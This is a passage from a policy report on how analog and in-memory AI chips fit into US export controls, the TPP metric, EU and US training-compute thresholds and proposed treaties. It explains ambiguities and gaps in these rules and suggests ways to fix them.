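Analog chips would relieve the power grid only modestly at first. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold up to 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, which its *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares with about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's. If analog chips displaced 2.9% of the work and used no power, they would save less than 0.9 gigawatts, and new data centres would soon use that up. They could still make a real difference at a site whose grid connection is too small, and such sites may be their first data-centre customers.

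Morgan reports that AMD says it has enough wafers, packaging and HBM to more than double its data-centre business in 2027, with a little to spare. If other suppliers also catch up, the shortage could ease before analog chips are ready for data centres.

Money could then become the main constraint. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that can't borrow much more will look for cheaper hardware before they look for lower electricity bills. A low price per token would then be a better selling point for analog chips than a high TOPS/W.

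## How compute rules would apply to analog chips

Governments that want to monitor or limit powerful AI often start with chips, because very few companies can make the hardware that trains a model, while anyone can copy a finished one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons why computing power is a good target for regulation. Large AI systems need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop a buyer from getting them. Their number and speed are easy to measure. A handful of companies control key steps in making them, such as producing the machines that print the smallest features with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

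Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed limits. Analog chips add a more basic difficulty, because it isn't obvious how to count their operations.

Analog chips would also make the supply chain less dependent on a few suppliers. Mythic's analog die needs no HBM and no EUV machine, and many factories can run its 28-nanometre process. But Vanguard also has a 5-nanometre digital die, so the whole product still depends on one of the few leading manufacturers.

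The low power of analog chips would have a limited effect on detection, because it is already hard to detect someone running a model. Eight H200s, enough to hold a trillion 8-bit weights, draw only about 5.6 kilowatts. For the same model, 12,500 of Mythic's current chips would draw about 37 kilowatts. Mythic's proposed data-centre system would draw about 717 watts (1,024 chiplets at 0.7 watts each), roughly the power of one H100, and if Mythic's claims hold, it would equal 43 H100s by the US export-control measure. But electricity use mainly reveals training runs and very large services, and training would still need GPUs.

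### The analog paragraph that disappeared

US export controls once covered analog chips explicitly. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added an entry for advanced AI chips, ECCN 3A090, to the list of goods that need an export licence. The entry covered chips whose TOPS multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting volatile memory. BIS fixed the bit length of analog units at 8, so their limit was 600 TOPS. The notes listed memristors, analog multipliers and units with "analog or multi-level nonvolatile weights", which describes Mythic's flash cells well.

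The method of counting operations assigned 2N − 1 operations to a unit with N inputs, and it counted each adjustable weight as an input. Taken literally, this gave a column with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 weights 4,095 operations, about twice the usual count. On that reading, the limit for an analog chip would have been about 300 TOPS by the industry's usual count.

Companies complained that "operations" had no agreed definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a simpler measure, total processing performance (TPP). The same rule removed the paragraph on analog chips, and the entry now covers chips with "one or more digital processing units". The change made little practical difference at the time, because no analog chip on sale came close to the old limit.

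The full entry appears in a correction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Lawyers could read it in two ways. On a narrow reading, only digital units count, so Mythic's arrays add nothing to the chip's TPP. On a broad reading, a chip with even one digital unit falls under the entry, and its analog arrays count too, because BIS adds up TPP over "all processing units" without the word "digital". Mythic's chips would qualify on the broad reading because they have digital processors in every tile.

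The notes do name "in-memory processors" among the chips covered. This favours the broad reading but doesn't settle the matter, since d-Matrix and others make digital in-memory chips. The list isn't decisive in any case. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how the controls also reach ordinary processors (CPUs), which BIS left off the list.

### Calculating TPP for an analog chip

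If analog operations count, the calculation is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, so 2 × MacTOPS is the usual TOPS figure. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers in the multiplication. EnCharge's EN100 performs 200 TOPS at 8 bits:

200 × 8 = 1,600

A Mythic chiplet that drew 0.7 watts and reached the claimed 120 TOPS/W would perform 84 TOPS:

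0.7 × 120 × 8 = 672

The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if it is not designed or marketed for data centres.

| Chip | Peak speed | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1 | 25 TOPS at 8 bits | 200 | Below every limit |
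| Mythic data-centre chiplet, as claimed | 84 TOPS at 8 bits | 672 | Below every limit |
| EnCharge EN100 | 200 TOPS at 8 bits | 1,600 | Exactly at the lowest limit |
| d-Matrix Corsair, each of its two chips | 1,200 TOPS at 8 bits | 9,600 | Covered |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 TOPS at 16 bits | 15,840 | Covered |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 TOPS at 8 bits | 140,000 | Covered |

The EN100, at 200 TOPS, is right at the entry's threshold, and at 199 it would not be covered. Its status therefore depends on its die area and its market. EnCharge currently sells it for laptops, factories and other uses outside data centres, so the exemption should apply.

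BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so Mythic's advertising could raise its chips' TPP. A 0.7-watt chiplet would have a TPP of only 29 at the 5.2 TOPS/W that Mythic's 2022 chip achieved.

Bit length is harder to determine, because a voltage has no bit length. The natural choice is the length of the digital input to the DAC, usually 8 bits. This overstates an analog chip's precision, because errors often limit its weights to about 4 bits.

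The definition of TPP is also ambiguous for chips that send their inputs one bit at a time. A chip that performs 100 TOPS on 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights does so through 800 trillion smaller operations per second, each combining one input bit with a whole weight. The longer number in each small operation still has 8 bits, so a literal calculation gives a TPP of 6,400 instead of 800, though the manufacturer would surely advertise 100 TOPS. Digital in-memory chips that work this way have the same problem.

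The entry implies that all the dies in one package count together, though it doesn't say so outright. It adds up the area of several dies and refers to the transistors in the "final packaged IC". On this reading, eight of Mythic's chiplets would exceed the main limit if they shared a package, with a combined TPP of 5,376, but not if they were packaged separately.

### Silicon that doesn't count

In 2023 BIS added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips to match a restricted one. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the stricter category if its density is 5.92 or more, and into the less strict category if its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. For the EN100, these densities correspond to die areas of about 270 and 500 square millimetres.

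Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area used to calculate performance density. In these transistors, the channel rises above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it, a design that became standard at around 16 nanometres. Mythic's 40-nanometre chip uses flat transistors, so its counted area is zero. Density is performance divided by area, so it can't be calculated for this chip, and the definition has no rule for this case. BIS probably meant to exclude chips made on older processes from the density test.

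The result is stranger for a product that combines old and new dies, as Vanguard will. Suppose one package held three units, each with the claimed 84 TOPS, for a total TPP of 2,016. On the broad reading, the analog operations would count towards performance, but only the 5-nanometre digital dies would count towards area. If those dies covered less than 340 square millimetres, the package's performance density would exceed 5.92. It could therefore need a licence because most of its silicon was made on an older process and left out of the area calculation.

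If BIS counted all silicon, the M1 would have a performance density of about 1, compared with 19 for the H100. Mythic's current chips do much less arithmetic per square millimetre than a GPU, even though they use little power.

### Many small chips

The larger gap in the rules concerns systems made of many small chips. Together, Mythic's 1,024 chiplets would have a TPP of about 688,000, equal to 43 H100s or five Rubins. But if they were packaged separately, none would reach a TPP of 1,600, so the density limit would not apply to them. BIS has explained that 3A090 and 4A090, the matching entry for computers, are based on the performance of a single chip. An older measure adds up the performance of all the processors in a computer, but it counts 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which these chips don't do.

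A buyer could do the same with small digital chips that keep their weights in place, as IBM does with its NorthPole cards.

The size of the gap depends on how accurate Mythic's claims are. At the M1's efficiency of 6 to 8 TOPS/W, the 1,024 chiplets would equal two or three H100s. Other rules, such as those on military users, could still apply. BIS has a lower-level entry, 3A991, which in 2022 covered chips of 8 TOPS or more and named in-memory processors, but its anti-terrorism controls affect only a few countries.

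The same gap affects the rule on remote access that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in November 2026. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping.

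Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Twelve million TPP is the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which draw some 530 kilowatts. On Mythic's figures, 17,900 chiplets would provide the same TPP while drawing 12.5 kilowatts. But the rule covers chips classified under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, so a supplier could ship chiplets that fall below the limits in those entries without this licence.

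The DRAM bandwidth limit in U.S. export rules doesn't capture the memory speed of in-memory chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The bandwidth limit makes sense for GPUs, because their decode speed depends on DRAM bandwidth. A flash chip doesn't use DRAM for its weights, so it meets the limit no matter how fast it processes them. The digital Groq 3 would also meet the limit, although it reads its SRAM at 150,000 gigabytes per second.

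### Chinese chips on older processes

Export limits on finished chips don't stop China from making its own. To restrict that production, the United States relies mainly on controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM. Analog designs could partly avoid both controls.

The equipment controls that began in 2022 focus on factories for advanced chips: logic chips with non-planar transistors or made at 16/14 nanometres or below, NAND flash with 128 or more layers, and the densest DRAM. A 28-nanometre flash process is outside these limits. When a commenter warned in 2023 that China might flood the world with older types of chip, BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to affect China's production of them.

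The HBM control covers DRAM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package or stack. An HBM3 stack delivers roughly 7. The control doesn't cover flash, because flash isn't DRAM, and a chip that keeps its weights in flash would need fast DRAM mainly for long KV caches.

A design like IBM and Micron's could be especially attractive to China. It bonds a logic wafer to flash with 48 tiers, far below the 128-layer limit. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds logic wafers to NAND wafers in its ordinary storage products. The controls cover the 14-nanometre process used for IBM's logic wafer, but a Chinese company could try an older process and accept larger circuits.

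China is interested in analog computing, but its best-publicised chip, Anatrix's AX100, is a weak example of this route because it solves matrix equations and does not run language models. Anatrix says mature processes can produce the chip, according to Global Times. A Chinese analog substitute for a GPU would face the same limits on capacity and accuracy as analog chips made elsewhere.

One commenter on the 2022 rule expected China to explore every viable path to the frontier of AI as the gap in chips grew. Analog computing is a plausible path for a country that has plenty of older factories and is short of HBM. In the near term it would help most with cameras, drones and other small devices. These have military uses, and BIS lists automatic target recognition and unmanned combat systems among its concerns. A small analog chip could run a vision model for either, and the M1's TPP of 200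 is far too low for 3A090 to restrict it.

BIS also makes foundries check their customers. A January 2025 rule requires a foundry to presume that certain logic chips it exports are restricted data-centre chips if they are made at 16/14 nanometres or below or have non-planar transistors. The foundry can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip, or in some cases if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In April 2026, BIS postponed a deadline in this rule, and in November it narrowed the exceptions.

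A 28-nanometre analog die falls outside the presumption. Even if BIS extended it to older processes, the transistor count would be a poor test, because a single flash transistor can do an 8-bit multiplication that takes a digital circuit a thousand transistors or more.

### Training thresholds

Other laws regulate models according to how much computation went into training them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act uses the same number.

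An analog multiplication is not strictly an integer or floating-point operation. The EU defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, and a current through a flash cell involves none. A developer who trained a model on analog chips could in theory argue that much of the computation didn't count under such rules.

This argument would probably fail in practice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate training computation from the model itself instead of from the hardware. The usual formula is

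operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Training a model that uses 50 billion weights per token on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations on any chip. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since no analog chip can train a large model today, nobody has had much reason to test the wording.

When an inference-only chip answers users' questions, it adds nothing to a training total, but the AI Act's introductory text explicitly includes inference used to generate synthetic training data. If a finished model used 100 billion weights per token to write 10 trillion tokens of training text, it would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. Flash chips would suit this job because the model's weights can stay fixed throughout. An auditor who looked only at a developer's GPUs would miss the operations done on flash chips.

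### Limits counted in H100s

Some proposed international agreements would limit hardware directly. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

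The limit of 16 makes sense for training, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. It makes much less sense for fixed-weight chips. If Mythic's claims hold, its 1,024-chiplet system would need monitoring even though it could not train a language model. If the system were only as efficient as the M1, it would be far below the limit.

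Honda and Mythic imagine cars with 100,000 TOPS of analog compute. At 8 bits, each car would have a TPP of 800,000, equal to about 50 H100s. A treaty that counted analog operations at face value would classify every such car as a monitored cluster, but a treaty that exempted them would also exempt a warehouse full of the same chips running a powerful model.

### Is a chip that can't train a problem?

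One concern is that efficient chips let more people use powerful models without anyone noticing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that when computing becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given capability, while the developers with the most hardware use the same gains to move further ahead. Those developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before the capabilities spread.

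Cheap analog inference would shorten that time for anyone who already had the model's weights. A company or government could run many copies of an open model on chips that no export rule covered. Forecasts of AI capacity based on the power use of Nvidia's chips would also be too low.

The opposing argument is that somebody has to train a model before anyone can run it. Training large models still takes GPUs or similar digital chips, which are visible, scarce and already regulated. Flash chips can't easily switch from inference to training, so unlike GPUs bought for inference, they don't give their owner hidden capacity for a forbidden training run.

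The stronger argument depends on the rule's purpose. Fixed-weight chips pose little threat to a cap on training, except through the synthetic data they could produce. They matter more to export controls, because BIS wants to limit China's deployment of AI models as well as its development of them. But BIS has also asked for help excluding chips that don't raise concerns about training large AI systems, and a maker of fixed-weight chips could reasonably ask for an exclusion on that basis.

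For now the worry is mostly hypothetical, since the analog chips on sale are too small for language models. EnCharge's design would need separate treatment if it is scaled up, because it can load new weights and so isn't tied to one model.

Flash also keeps a model in the chip when the power is off. This adds little to the risk of smuggling a large model, because a trillion 8-bit weights already fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. It matters more for a drone or camera that someone else obtains with the model still inside. The US had created a separate export classification, ECCN 4E091, for certain model weights, but Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed it in the November 2026 rule.

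### Better ways to measure

The simplest fix would be to put analog units back into 3A090. BIS could define bit length as that of the digital number entering the array, count the full multiplication when inputs arrive one bit at a time, and include all processing dies in the area. These changes would remove most of the ambiguity without affecting any analog chip now on sale, except perhaps the EN100.

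Closing the gap for small chips would require a limit on whole systems. BIS already uses one for remote access, and it could apply a similar limit to boards and servers sold for data centres. An exemption for vehicles and consumer devices would exclude the Honda cars, but it would also give smugglers a reason to take chips out of exempt products.

Another approach is to measure delivered performance, such as tokens per second on a standard model. Peak speed can be very misleading for decode. With all its arrays busy, the M1076 could apply about 8.3 trillion weights per second. An H100 can fetch only about 3.35 trillion 8-bit weights per second from HBM, yet its TPP is 79 times that of the M1076. With large batches, however, the H100 is far faster.

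A delivered-performance test would therefore have to fix the batch size and the other conditions needed for a fair comparison of efficiency. Companies would tune their chips to the test, or avoid tuning them until they had a licence. Better software could also raise a chip's performance after it had been exported. Peak speed has the advantage that an official can calculate it from a data sheet.

Max Hawkins, a researcher at Georgia Tech, proposes in *Back to Bits* (2025) to measure computation by information, as engineers already do for communication. An operation counts for more if its output removes more uncertainty. This would put exact and noisy chips on one scale. For example, if an analog column's error is 2.5% of the normal spread of its outputs, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives

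½ × log₂(1 + 1 / 0.025²) ≈ 5.3 bits

of information per output, even if the ADC delivers 8. But the amount of work depends partly on the data, so a regulator would have to use the hardware's theoretical maximum or agree on standard inputs. The idea is promising for comparing chips but not yet practical for a customs officer.

Regulators could more easily check how many weights a chip can hold and how many it can apply per second from any kind of memory. Capacity limits which models a fixed-weight chip can run, and a limit on the rate would extend the existing limit on DRAM bandwidth to flash and SRAM. Regulators would still need TPP for training and prefill, where GPUs use each weight many times.

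They could also track each kind of hardware separately, since GPUs depend on HBM and advanced packaging while analog chips depend on cell density and converters. Tracking analog chips would mean testing new products on language models and watching for large orders of flash wafers or bonded NAND and logic. BIS already consults a technical advisory committee when it revises the limits, and could ask the committee to examine analog chips well before anyone sells one that can hold billions of weights.
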